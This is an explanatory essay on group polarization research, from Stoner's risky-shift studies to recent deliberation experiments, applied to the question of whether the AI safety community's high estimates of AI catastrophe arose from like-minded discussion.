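# Group Polarization and Estimates of AI Catastrophe

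## What is group polarization, and why is it raised about AI risk?

Group polarization is the finding in social psychology that people who lean the same way on a question tend to lean further that way after discussing it together. Psychologists have studied it since the 1960s, mostly with attitudes and decisions about risk. More recently, critics have raised it about the AI safety community, the researchers and writers who work on preventing disasters from advanced AI. Many people in that community think there is a substantial chance that AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity, and critics suspect that they came to believe this by discussing it with one another.

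Suppose five colleagues have to judge how likely a new product is to reach its sales target, on a scale from 0 (no chance) to 8 (certain). Before they talk, they privately write down 5, 6, 6, 6 and 7, for an average of 6. Afterwards they write down 6, 7, 7, 7 and 8, for an average of 7. An observer would probably have expected the discussion to pull everyone toward the original average. Conventional wisdom before 1961 also held that groups compromise and avoid risks, according to Sunstein (1999) in *The Law of Group Polarization*. The individual numbers here are invented, but the size of the shift follows a rule of thumb from Chicago Booth's *Polarization*, an excerpt from a 2015 book by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the psychologist Reid Hastie. On the same scale, a group with a median of 6 usually ends at 7, and a group with a median of 3 usually ends at 2.

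Group polarization can move estimates in either direction. If it affects estimates of AI risk at all, sceptics who mostly talk to other sceptics should lower theirs. "More extreme" here means only "nearer the end of the scale that the group already favoured". Philosophers of extreme belief, such as Malcom and Ranalli in *Extreme Beliefs and Echo Chambers*, distinguish beliefs that few people share from beliefs that people ought not to hold. A group can polarize without adopting either kind.

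Group polarization occurs in like-minded groups, whose members lean the same way before discussion starts. When members lean in opposite directions, they often move toward each other, which psychologists call depolarization. Even like-minded groups don't always polarize, and Sunstein describes these patterns as only statistical regularities.

### What people confuse it with

People also use "polarization" to mean two camps in a society moving apart. Group polarization happens within a single group, though it can widen the gap between two camps if the members of each talk mainly to one another.

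Groupthink is the psychologist Irving Janis's account of how close-knit groups make bad decisions when members' wish to agree keeps them from looking realistically at the alternatives. Group polarization differs in that it can happen even when no one suppresses objections and the group makes no decision.

The term "echo chamber" describes a group's setting rather than a change in its members' views. Malcom and Ranalli describe two versions. In one, members mostly hear the group's own views and rarely encounter contrary information. In the other, they hear outsiders but don't trust them.

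Selection is the hardest of the four to distinguish from group polarization, because it moves the group's average without anyone changing their mind. If the colleague who wrote 5 quits before the discussion starts, the average rises from 6 to 6.25. The two processes can also occur together. Sunstein (2019), in *Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization*, describes how members who dislike a group's direction leave, which reinforces the shift among those who stay.

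### Catastrophe estimates

A catastrophe estimate is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Insiders usually call it "p(doom)". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Two people with identical beliefs can therefore give quite different numbers.

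Survey designers try to define the outcome they ask about. The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a large poll of AI researchers, included a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In its 2022 existential risk tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked separately about extinction and "catastrophe", which it defined as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. Because these outcomes differ, estimates from the two sources are not interchangeable.

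Broadly, four sorts of people make these estimates.

AI safety researchers give the highest ones, and they don't agree with each other. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 46% for Paul Christiano, more than 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky and 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy. (These are people well known for their numbers, so the list is no guide to the typical member of the field.)

Most other AI researchers give much lower estimates. Kauk (2026) used the 2023 survey as a human baseline for chatbots' answers in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. The 1,321 researchers who answered the question above gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high figures.

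Superforecasters, who were highly accurate on short-run questions in earlier tournaments, tend to give even lower estimates. Ezra Karger, who worked on the 2022 tournament, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that superforecasters put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1%, while experts in the various risks put it at 6%.

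Whether the public is more or less worried than the specialists depends on the question. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, covered a much smaller harm, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave the highest probability, 70%, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the public.

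Estimates of the probability of catastrophe don't measure how worried people are about it. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about disinformation. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what concerns them most.

Nobody can yet check whose estimate is right, and it won't be easy later. The disaster has not happened, many of the questions run to 2100 or have no date, and extinction would leave nobody to score the forecasts. If humanity is fine in 2100, that won't settle much either, because it would surprise neither someone who put the risk at 2% nor someone who put it at 20%. Forecasters normally get around this by collecting many forecasts and checking whether the events they rated at 20% happened about a fifth of the time, but there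 are no past AI catastrophes to count.

One could instead trust the forecasters who have done well on questions with known answers. The tournament's organisers tested this once 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risk. AI progress had surprised superforecasters more than domain experts. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, while the experts had given 8.6%. But the two groups scored about the same across all the resolved questions, so the track record doesn't favour either group's estimate of catastrophe.

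Some people who give these numbers put little weight on them. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, has put the risk at 10–20%, but Axios quotes him calling such figures "a wild guess". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10% estimate inside an AI lab can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. This makes changes hard to interpret, because someone who goes from 10% to 20% may have learned something or may have picked up the way colleagues talk.

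### Odds and log-odds

Log-odds measure changes of this sort better than percentages do. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% gives odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, or 1 to 4. If a piece of news is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a world that isn't, it should double a person's odds, wherever that person started. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so doubling the odds always adds the same amount to them (about 0.30 with logarithms to base 10).

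| Estimate before | Odds | Log-odds | Estimate after the odds double | Log-odds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 0.0012 | −2.92 | 0.24% | −2.62 |
| 5% | 0.053 | −1.28 | 9.5% | −0.98 |
| 20% | 0.25 | −0.60 | 33.3% | −0.30 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 66.7% | 0.30 |

The same evidence moves one person's estimate by 13 percentage points and another's by barely a tenth of a point, and both have responded correctly. Measuring the changes in percentage points can make the first person seem excitable and the second stubborn.

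The 0.12% and 20% in the table are actual estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which describes 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned participants put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The concerned group's odds were about 208 times the sceptics' odds. Multiplying the concerned group's odds by 208 again gives a probability of 98%, so on the log-odds scale 20% is as far from 0.12% as it is from 98%.

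Independent pieces of evidence add on this scale. Two unrelated arguments that each justify doubling the odds should move a person from 20% to 50%. If the second argument only restates the first, the estimate should rise to just 33%. In a long conversation among friends, it isn't always obvious whether an argument is new or a restatement.

The scale also creates a problem for applying group polarization to AI risk, because log-odds are zero at 50%. A group whose members all say 20% therefore leans toward "no catastrophe", and the rule that takes a median of 3 down to 2 would, applied literally, lower that group's estimates. Polarization would raise them only if the neutral point were somewhere else. Perhaps it is whatever most other people think, so that 20% counts as a lean toward doom when AI researchers say 5%. Or perhaps members lean toward one side of a broader question, such as whether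 AI is dangerous, and their estimates follow. Either is plausible, but it is an extra assumption.

### Three claims in one suspicion

There are decent reasons to wonder whether the AI safety community is prone to group polarization. *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy* (Sunstein 2002) argues that the groups most prone to shift are those that start out extreme, share a salient identity, and meet regularly without much exposure to competing views. Critics think this describes the AI safety community fairly well, and some insiders have said the same. However, estimates of the probability of catastrophe within the community include both 46% and 99.9%. Nearly everyone in it leans toward seeing AI as a serious danger, but members seem more divided on whether catastrophe is more likely than not, and discussing that question might well bring their estimates closer together.

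To say that people "talked themselves into" high estimates of AI risk is to claim that their estimates rose, that discussion caused the rise, and that the rise was unwarranted. These claims need different evidence, because each could be false even if the ones before it are true.

Showing that estimates rose requires asking the same question at two dates, either of the same people or of people recruited in the same way. High estimates alone are not enough, since a person may have joined the group with an estimate of 40% and kept it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) lists four rounds of the survey of AI researchers between 2016 and 2024, but these cover a much wider population than the group suspected of polarizing. There is little data on individuals, though *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports estimates of 20% in 2021 and 80% in 2023 for Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher.

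Discussion may not have caused this rise, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 also came out between 2021 and 2023, and forecasters link the danger to the speed of progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid. A person who becomes convinced that progress will be rapid could therefore raise their estimate several times over without talking to anyone. To attribute a rise to discussion, one needs a comparison with similar people who saw the same news but didn't discuss it.

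Selection is a problem here too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a poll of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026 by Soares, who argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Among the 89 people whose responses could be matched, the median answer rose from the 40–60% range before the event to the 60–80% range after it, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most of the gap between the audience's answers and the AI researchers' 5% existed before the talk, although the question was worded slightly differently. The audience had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably pushed answers up. The rise after the talk isn't clearly group polarization either, because the audience mostly listened to an advocate and a moderator who put counterarguments to him, and there was no comparison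 group of people who didn't attend.

Even if someone showed that discussion raised the estimates, they would still need separate evidence that the higher estimates were wrong. Sunstein and Hastie write in Chicago Booth's excerpt that polarization moves a group closer to the truth if its members lean toward the right answer, and amplifies their mistake if they lean the wrong way. They give the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long a task will take, as a case where groups do worse than individuals. Nobody can look up the right answer for AI catastrophe, so the evidence has to come from the discussion itself. Members may have heard sound arguments that were new to them, heard the same argument repeatedly, or simply noticed where everybody else stood. A survey that records only the estimates before and after can't distinguish these possibilities.

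## What happened in experiments when like-minded people deliberated?

Unlike a survey of the AI safety community, an experiment can control who talks to whom. Researchers put people who agree in one room and people who disagree in another, ask everyone the same questions before and after the discussion, and compare the changes. In the early experiments, like-minded groups fairly consistently moved further in the direction they already leaned. Later results are more mixed, and in some experiments like-minded groups became more moderate.

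### Stoner's choice dilemmas

The research began with a 1961 master's thesis by James Stoner, a student at MIT who wanted to know whether groups take more or fewer risks than individuals. He gave management students 12 "choice dilemmas", short stories about someone who must choose between a safe option and a more attractive risky one. In one, an electrical engineer with a secure job and a modest salary gets an offer from a new company, which will make him much better off if it survives. The students had to give the lowest chance of survival at which they would advise him to accept. A student who answered "3 in 10" was willing to take more risk than one who answered "7 in 10".

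The students first answered alone. They then met in groups of about six, discussed each dilemma and had to agree on a single answer. Nearly all the groups tended to settle on riskier advice than their members had given beforehand. When the students answered alone again, their private advice had become riskier too. Psychologists called this the "risky shift".

The students answered with probabilities, but these measured how much risk they would accept, not how likely they thought the company was to survive. Someone can become more willing to take a gamble without changing their estimate of the odds, so the result is not direct evidence about catastrophe estimates.

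"Risky shift" also turned out to be an inaccurate name. One of the dilemmas concerns a couple considering marriage despite some sharp disagreements, and groups that discuss it tend to end up more cautious than their members began. Other researchers then wrote new dilemmas that produced cautious shifts fairly reliably. Discussion moved groups further toward whichever option, risky or safe, their members already leaned toward.

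In 1969 the psychologists Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found the same pattern with questions that had nothing to do with gambles. They asked French students about President de Gaulle and the United States, had small groups agree on an answer to each question, and then asked each student again in private. *Going to Extremes* (Sunstein, 2009) reports that the students began by liking their president and mildly distrusting American intentions on foreign aid. After talking, they liked the president more and distrusted the Americans more. A general taste for risk can't explain why their attitudes became more positive on one subject and more negative on the other.

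In both experiments the groups had to agree on an answer, and people who have just agreed to an answer may simply stick to it. Sunstein (2000), in *Deliberative Trouble*, points out that researchers often conflate shifts in a group's joint decision with shifts in the members' own anonymous answers. Some researchers call the first a "choice shift" and reserve "group polarization" for the second. Shifts in members' own answers matter more for AI risk, since the AI safety community doesn't vote on an official probability of doom.

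### Boulder and Colorado Springs

Perhaps the best-known experiment on political attitudes took place in Colorado in 2005. *What Happened on Deliberation Day* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes its 63 participants, who came from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. To make the groups like-minded, the researchers asked people what they thought of Dick Cheney, then the Republican vice president, and excused anyone who liked him in Boulder or didn't like him in Colorado Springs. That left five groups from each city, usually with six members.

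Each group discussed whether states should allow civil unions for same-sex couples, whether employers should practise affirmative action, and whether the United States should sign a treaty on global warming. Members rated their agreement anonymously from 0 to 10, talked for 15 minutes, tried to reach a public verdict, and then gave anonymous ratings again.

In almost every group, members ended up with more extreme positions. The liberals went from mildly to strongly favouring affirmative action, while the conservatives became more opposed to it. The conservatives' change on the climate treaty was probably the most striking, because most were neutral before the discussion and strongly opposed afterwards.

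Members' views also converged. According to Sunstein, many groups began with a fair amount of internal disagreement, and their private ratings were much closer together after the discussion. A group can polarize without converging, as in the earlier example, where each of the five colleagues moved up by one point. In Colorado, the group averages also became more extreme, and the two cities' groups ended up further apart on all three questions.

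The people from Colorado Springs had no strong view on the treaty, but they leaned conservative, and they moved the way their politics would suggest. This is some evidence that a group's lean on a broad question can affect its answers to more specific ones. A group that puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% could then polarize upward because its members share a broader view, such as that AI is dangerous. The evidence is weak because it comes from five groups and one issue. The researchers also labelled 5 on their scale "disagree slightly", so a conservative near the middle may already have leaned against the treaty.

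 The researchers had also labelled 5 on their scale "disagree slightly", so a conservative near the middle may already have leaned against the treaty.

Because the experiment included no mixed groups, it can't show how much of the change came from the groups' like-mindedness and how much any discussion of these subjects would have produced.

### How much of a law is it?

Sunstein called his 1999 paper *The Law of Group Polarization*, but in the text he writes more carefully of an "empirical regularity". In *Going to Extremes*, he says researchers have found the effect in hundreds of studies in more than a dozen countries, including Afghanistan, Taiwan and New Zealand. That is good evidence that the effect isn't peculiar to American students, but a count of the studies that found it doesn't show how often like-minded groups fail to polarize.

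Some of the exceptions come from Sunstein's own work on judges. The US federal courts of appeals randomly assign three judges to each case, so some panels consist entirely of Republican appointees and others entirely of Democratic ones. Sunstein and his colleagues collected tens of thousands of votes, mostly in ideologically contested cases, and classified them as liberal or conservative. Overall, Democratic appointees cast liberal votes 15 percentage points more often than Republican appointees. Among judges who sat only with appointees of the same party, the gap was 34 points.

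But in cases about abortion, capital punishment and national security, it made no difference who else was on the panel. Sunstein suspects that judges feel too strongly about these subjects for their colleagues to move them. (Even where the panel did matter, a lone Democratic appointee may have voted with two Republican colleagues without being persuaded.) If Sunstein is right about strong convictions, discussion might move newcomers to AI safety more than people who have been arguing about it for fifteen years, but none of these studies tested this.

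In a footnote to the 1999 paper, Sunstein concedes that groups in the political scientist James Fishkin's "deliberative polls" are another exception because they don't systematically polarize. He attributes this to the briefing materials that participants receive. In the experiments behind the "law", participants had to supply the arguments themselves.

So "law" is too strong if it means that any group that talks will go to extremes, but it is a fairly accurate description of what usually happens when people who already agree talk freely among themselves.

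### When a group contains both sides

In two experiments with 455 undergraduates, described in *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*, the psychologists Amiram Vinokur and Eugene Burnstein formed each group from two subgroups of similar size that favoured opposite sides of an issue. They chose divided groups because two theories of why groups shift, one based on comparison with others and one based on arguments, make opposite predictions for such groups but the same prediction for like-minded ones.

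The subgroups moved toward each other, and by a lot. The usual polarization appeared as well, but it was small by comparison.

A group can polarize and depolarize at the same time. Suppose that three members of a group start at 2 on a scale from 0 to 8 and three start at 7. Their average is 4.5, slightly above the midpoint of 4. After the discussion, the first three are at 4 and the others are at 6. The gap between the subgroups has shrunk from 5 points to 2, which is depolarization, though the average alone would not show it. The group's average has also risen to 5, a little further toward the end it already favoured, which is polarization.

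Something similar could happen among AI safety researchers, who are divided on whether catastrophe is more likely than not. If they behaved like these undergraduates, discussing that question would mainly bring the two camps closer together, and the average might hardly move. They might also converge less than the students did, because Vinokur and Burnstein found less convergence on more popular topics, and AI researchers have discussed this one many times.

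### Moderators, briefings and rules

Many political scientists wanted governments to consult groups of ordinary citizens, which would be a bad idea if discussion drives people to extremes. They therefore tested discussions with moderators, factual briefings and rules of conduct, and often got different results from the psychologists.

One such experiment, held in Turku, Finland, in 2012, was about immigration. The organisers surveyed a random sample of residents and scored their attitudes from 0 to 14, with higher scores for people more favourable to immigration. They excluded people with scores in the middle and randomly assigned volunteers from the rest to like-minded groups, mixed groups with four members from each side, or a control group that only answered the surveys. In total, 207 people took part in 26 groups. Everyone heard a balanced briefing on basic facts, and trained moderators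 read out rules that members should justify their opinions and be open to those of others. The groups talked for about four hours, including lunch, and members then filled in individual questionnaires instead of reaching a group verdict.

Like-minded groups do not always polarize. In groups made up of opponents of immigration, members moved 0.67 points in favour of it, and three weeks later they were 1.1 points more favourable than at the start. Opponents in mixed groups moved 1.8 points in the same direction. Supporters of immigration did not change their views in mixed groups, but became slightly more favourable in like-minded ones. This was the only sign of group polarization, and it was barely statistically significant.

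The control group weakens the evidence for this apparent reversal of Sunstein's law. Opponents of immigration who did not take part in a discussion also became more favourable, by 0.49 points, so discussion may account for only about 0.2 of the 0.67-point change. Supporters in the control group became 0.51 points less favourable, so compared with them, the supporters who talked to one another polarized more than the raw figures suggest. Both changes in the control group could be regression to the mean, the tendency of people chosen for their extreme answers to give less extreme ones the next time.

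There were also only five like-minded groups of immigration opponents, and the strongest opponents tended not to attend. The results suggest that moderated discussion did not make opponents more extreme, but the evidence that it made them more moderate is weaker.

In *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions*, Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017) compared people who became more extreme with people who became more moderate during a Finnish deliberation experiment on immigration. The two groups had much the same social backgrounds, thinking styles and emotional profiles. The researchers object to treating moderation as a success and polarization as a failure, and their data give no reason to think that the polarizers were less thoughtful.

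The Turku experiment can't show whether the rules prevented polarization, because every group had them. Kim Strandberg, Staffan Himmelroos and Kimmo Grönlund tested this in *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions* (2019). They divided people by their attitudes toward a linguistic minority, then randomly assigned them to like-minded discussions with or without deliberative norms. Only the groups without norms polarized. Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues also conclude in the Swedish-language article *Samtal om svenskan* (2018) that rules and moderation counteract polarization in like-minded groups, but the two teams overlap heavily, so this isn't independent confirmation.

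This is probably the most useful result in the literature for anyone wondering about a particular community. Both kinds of group were like-minded, but only one kind polarized, so predicting what discussion will do to a group requires knowing how its members talk, not just that they agree.

### Deliberative polls

Deliberative polls go further than the Finnish experiments. The organisers recruit a random sample of the public, send everyone balanced briefing papers, and randomly assign participants to small, lightly moderated groups. Between discussions, participants question a panel of experts. The participants don't have to agree on anything, and the organisers firmly discourage them from voting, holding shows of hands or announcing which policy they prefer.

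Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions*, pooled 21 of these polls, on subjects from crime in Britain to public works in a Chinese township. The polls had 5,736 participants in 372 groups. Most groups discussed several issues, so the researchers could examine 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue.

The group's average moved toward the nearer end of the scale in 45% of these cases, slightly less than the 50% expected by chance. The average change was 0.022 toward the middle on a scale from 0 to 1. On a scale from 0 to 8, that would be less than 0.2 of a point, whereas Sunstein and Hastie's rule of thumb predicts a whole point in the opposite direction. Members' views became slightly more alike in about 60% of cases.

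A typical participant's answer moved quite a lot, by about 0.2 on the same scale from 0 to 1, but people moved in all directions and the changes mostly cancelled out.

Luskin and colleagues also explain why a move toward the extreme isn't necessarily a distortion. People who have never thought about an issue often give answers near the middle, and some of them ought to end up with firmer views after learning about it and weighing the arguments properly. People who have heard only one side may start out too extreme and ought to moderate. Unless one of these starting errors is much more common than the other, good discussion should produce polarization about half the time, which is close to what they found.

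But these polls are weak evidence about like-minded groups. Random assignment usually puts people from both sides in the same group, so a group that leans one way on average may still contain many dissenters. The polls also combine several safeguards, and the researchers acknowledge that there is little systematic evidence on which ones matter.

### An experiment closer to ordinary conversation

In *The Polarizing Effect of Partisan Echo Chambers*, Hobolt, Lawall and Tilley (2023) tried to get closer to normal political conversation, which rarely involves a trained moderator and a briefing paper, while keeping a large sample. They recruited 724 supporters of Britain's Labour and Conservative parties for online sessions about the government's new asylum policy. Most joined one of 86 groups of six to eight people, made up either of supporters of their own party or of an even mix of the two,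 and talked for 30 minutes. A facilitator asked each person for a brief opinion at the start and then mostly stayed out of the discussion. The groups didn't have to reach a decision.

Participants rated three parts of the policy from 0 to 10 before and after the session. Compared with fellow party supporters in mixed groups, Conservatives in like-minded groups shifted 0.54 points further toward supporting the policy, and Labour supporters in like-minded groups shifted 0.65 points further toward opposing it.

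Part of this difference could come from mixed groups moderating rather than like-minded groups polarizing. Participants who watched the introductory video but skipped the discussion provide a rough check. Relative to them, the like-minded Conservatives moved about 0.7 points toward the policy and the like-minded Labour supporters about 0.9 points away from it. That suggests real polarization, but the figures are uncertain because only 66 people skipped the discussion.

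Like the Turku experiment, the British one was about immigration and did not require a joint decision. But the British groups had far less guidance, and they polarized on both sides. The two experiments differ in many other ways, including the country, the length of the discussion and the use of party supporters, but the contrast fits what Strandberg and his colleagues found when they varied the rules directly.

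### Recent experiments

*Deliberation and Polarization*, a recent preprint, describes a laboratory experiment in which 216 participants divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organisation. Some groups were like-minded and others were mixed. Each group had to choose a division either unanimously or by taking the median of its members' proposals. Discussion moved decisions toward a fair split under both rules and in both kinds of group, but the effect disappeared when participants decided alone again.

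This is a clear failure to find polarization. The groups' decisions moved but the members' later choices did not, which is a reason to keep Sunstein's distinction between joint decisions and private views. But dividing money is an unusual task, because most people recognise an even split as fair and a selfish person may be embarrassed to argue against it. Estimates of AI risk have no such obvious compromise.

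In *Consensus or Diversity*, a 2026 study, Xia, Wang and colleagues at Delft University of Technology tried using AI to supply the missing side of an argument. Sixteen master's students, in four groups of four, discussed two Dutch climate policies in an online chatroom. One policy would require homeowners to make their buildings more energy-efficient, and the other would expand offshore wind power. Each discussion lasted 15 minutes and paused every few minutes for a message from a language model.

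In one version, the model looked for a view that nobody in the group had expressed. It drew on profiles built from a survey of more than 12,000 people in the Netherlands, introduced a person with the missing view, and made evidence-based arguments on that person's behalf. In the other, it summarised the discussion and pointed out common ground. Every group experienced both versions, with a different policy each time.

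Most groups became more moderate when the model argued for the missing side. When it looked for common ground, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned. The clearest case was a group in which three of the four members had opposed the policy from the start. This may be because the common ground in such a group is mostly opposition.

With only four groups, any of these results could be due to chance. The students were grouped at random, not by shared views, and they made no joint decision. No group talked without an AI, so we can't tell whether the search for common ground made things worse or just failed to help. Xia and colleagues call the findings descriptive, not conclusive. The idea is worth testing properly, and it would be fairly easy to try with a group of AI safety researchers.

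### What best predicts a shift

One popular suspicion is that groups polarize because they have to agree on something. The experiments don't line up that way.

| Experiment | Participants | Joint decision? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stoner | Management students | Yes | Riskier advice on most dilemmas |
| Moscovici and Zavalloni | French students | Yes | More extreme attitudes |
| Schkade and colleagues | 63 | Groups tried to reach one | More extreme attitudes, less spread |
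| Turku immigration experiment | 207 | No | Opponents moderated, supporters polarized slightly |
| Luskin and colleagues | 5,736, in random groups | No | Very slight moderation |
| Hobolt and colleagues | 724 | No | Like-minded groups more polarized than mixed ones |
| *Deliberation and Polarization* | 216 | Yes | Moderation, which then vanished |
| Xia and colleagues | 16, in random groups | No | Varied with the AI's role |

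The British groups polarized without having to reach a joint decision, while the groups that divided money had to reach one and became more moderate. Having to agree is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for polarization, though it may still make polarization more likely, as Luskin and colleagues believe.

The composition of a group is a better guide to whether it will polarize. Polarization is most likely when nearly everyone leans the same way, while a sizeable opposing subgroup tends to produce convergence. Polarization also seems less likely when something introduces the other side's arguments, such as briefing papers, experts or rules about justifying one's opinion. The experiment by Strandberg and his colleagues is the best evidence that the style of discussion itself makes a difference. People with very firm convictions may not change their views at all.

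By these standards, the AI safety community is a plausible but not obvious candidate for group polarization. Its members mostly lean the same way on whether AI is dangerous, and nobody moderates their conversations. However, many of them know the sceptics' arguments well, and some deliberately argue against their own side. This informal habit might work like the Finnish rules, or they might practise it too half-heartedly for it to matter.

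The experiments were also short, with discussions lasting from 15 minutes to a few days, usually among strangers. The longest follow-up described here came three weeks later. People in AI safety, by contrast, have been talking to one another for years. Repeated discussion could produce small shifts that add up to a large one, or the shifts could stop once everyone has heard what the others have to say.

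## How can exchanging arguments push a group further, and when is the move justified?

The simplest explanation of group polarization is that people learn from each other. Psychologists call this persuasive arguments theory. Its main developers were Vinokur and Burnstein, who also ran the experiments with evenly divided groups. If they are right, a group should stop shifting once everyone has heard everyone else's arguments. The theory doesn't settle whether the shift is justified, which depends on whether the arguments were different from each other and on what nobody in the group mentioned.

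### How the theory works

The argument pool for a question is all the arguments that the members of a group could bring to it. Each member knows only a few of them and leans whichever way those point. If most of the pool favours one side, most members will start out on that side, though often for different reasons.

Suppose five students are discussing Stoner's dilemma about the engineer and the new company, and all lean toward advising him to accept the job. One thinks he would learn more there. Another thinks his old employer would probably take him back if the new company failed. People mostly mention points that support their own view, so after ten minutes everyone has heard several new reasons to accept and hardly any to refuse. Each student now has a stronger case for accepting and gives riskier advice.

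This works only if the arguments are partly shared. If all five students had thought of the same reason, nobody would learn anything, and the theory predicts no shift. It also predicts no shift if the listeners think the new arguments are bad.

Sunstein credits the briefing papers used in deliberative polls with preventing systematic polarization. The theory offers a good explanation of how they could do this, because the papers introduce arguments that a like-minded group might never have produced.

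It also fits the results of *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*, in which the two sides of evenly divided groups moved toward each other. Exchanging arguments should bring the sides closer, since people are least likely to know the other side's arguments, whereas comparison with others should have driven them further apart. The weaker convergence on popular topics fits too, since the students had presumably already heard both sides' arguments.

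### Testing the theory

In an ordinary discussion, people hear arguments and find out where the others stand at the same time, so it's hard to say which moved them. Burnstein and Vinokur separated the two in experiments published in 1973 and 1974 by giving participants new arguments without revealing the other members' attitudes. In *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions* (1995), Brauer, Judd and Gliner count these experiments as support for the theory. They also cite a 1974 finding by Bishop and Myers that the number of arguments and the side they favour are good predictors of how far a group shifts.

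In *Novel argumentation and attitude change*, Vinokur and Burnstein (1978) then studied what makes an argument persuasive, using arguments people had written about the choice dilemmas. In one study, people found arguments that were both valid and new more persuasive than valid but obvious ones or new ones that seemed invalid. In another, participants read a set of valid arguments, some new and some obvious, and their attitudes moved in the direction of the new ones.

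"Valid" here means that the people rating the argument thought it was valid. A false statistic that nobody has heard before could persuade them just as well as a true one. Even if persuasive arguments theory is completely correct, it describes how people come to shift, without showing whether they should have.

Hinsz and Davis (1984), in *Persuasive Arguments Theory, Group Polarization, and Choice Shifts*, found that the number of arguments and their persuasiveness both matter. This was a problem for one version of the theory, in which a person's attitude is a weighted average of the arguments they know, because averaging five equally strong arguments gives the same result as one alone. If the number matters, people must be adding arguments together to some extent, as they should on the log-odds scale when the arguments are independent.

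Burnstein and Vinokur also used arguments to explain their rivals' evidence that people often admire choices more extreme than their own. From two experiments with 122 women students, described in *What do difference between own, admired, and attributed choices have to do*, they concluded that people admire extreme choices because such choices suggest that someone has good reasons. In *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, they held that arguments alone were an adequate explanation of polarization. Their critics Sanders and Baron thought that comparison with others motivates the shift and that arguments merely make it easier. A 1986 meta-analysis by Daniel Isenberg compares the two mechanisms.

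Recent experiments mostly fit the theory but don't test it very sharply. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), members of one-sided groups became more extreme during discussion, from 2.08 to 2.39 on a scale from 0 (neutral) to 3. Members of two-sided groups hardly changed (1.92 to 1.96). AI-guided reflection didn't reliably reduce the shift in one-sided groups. One would expect this if reflection can't supply arguments that nobody in the group has, but social comparison would also predict a shift in these groups.

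*Beyond Polarization* (2026) compares people who deliberated with people who only answered the survey twice. People exposed to balanced arguments softened their positions slightly more. In groups that gave better reasons, members' opinions also followed the support expressed in the discussion more closely, which suggests that the reasons accounted for some of the change in opinion.

*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) reports contrary evidence from a simulated discussion among AI agents. The researchers instructed some of the agents to agree more readily with arguments they hadn't heard before. The shift grew by 0.19 points, which was not enough to establish an increase. Novelty may matter less than Vinokur and Burnstein thought, or language models may not be very good at acting out this instruction. The result is weak evidence compared with experiments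 on people.

### Repeating one's own view

People in a discussion also state, defend and restate their own opinions, and Brauer and colleagues suspected that this alone makes those opinions more extreme. This is impossible to check in a normal conversation, because the people who talk most about a subject also tend to hear most about it.

Researchers put 140 students into groups of four who agreed on five political issues, such as cutting the military budget. The students met in pairs, and each had 30 seconds to state an opinion on whichever issue was printed on a slip of paper. Then everyone changed partners. Following a fixed schedule over 15 meetings, each student stated a view on some issues as many as six times and on others not at all. As a result, how often a student spoke about an issue was almost unrelated to how often they heard about it.

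The more often students had stated a view, the more extreme it became. Each extra statement added about 0.09 points on a scale from 0 (neutral) to 14. Hearing others repeat themselves had no reliable effect, but hearing from more people seemed to add about 0.21 points per person (p = 0.051).

These numbers are small, but so was the total shift, with issues the students discussed ending up about one point more extreme than issues they didn't. On average, a student stated a view on a discussed issue 2.6 times and heard about it from 1.4 people. By a rough calculation, repeating oneself produced about a quarter of the polarization and hearing from others produced slightly more.

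Brauer and colleagues then analyzed 32 of the 60 statements from each of 16 groups. Two coders marked each argument in these statements as new, already used by the speaker, or borrowed from someone else. Repetition had a stronger effect in groups whose members borrowed each other's arguments more (a correlation of 0.62), even after allowing for the quality of the arguments. The correlation is probably too high, because the researchers had picked the groups where repetition had the largest and smallest effects.

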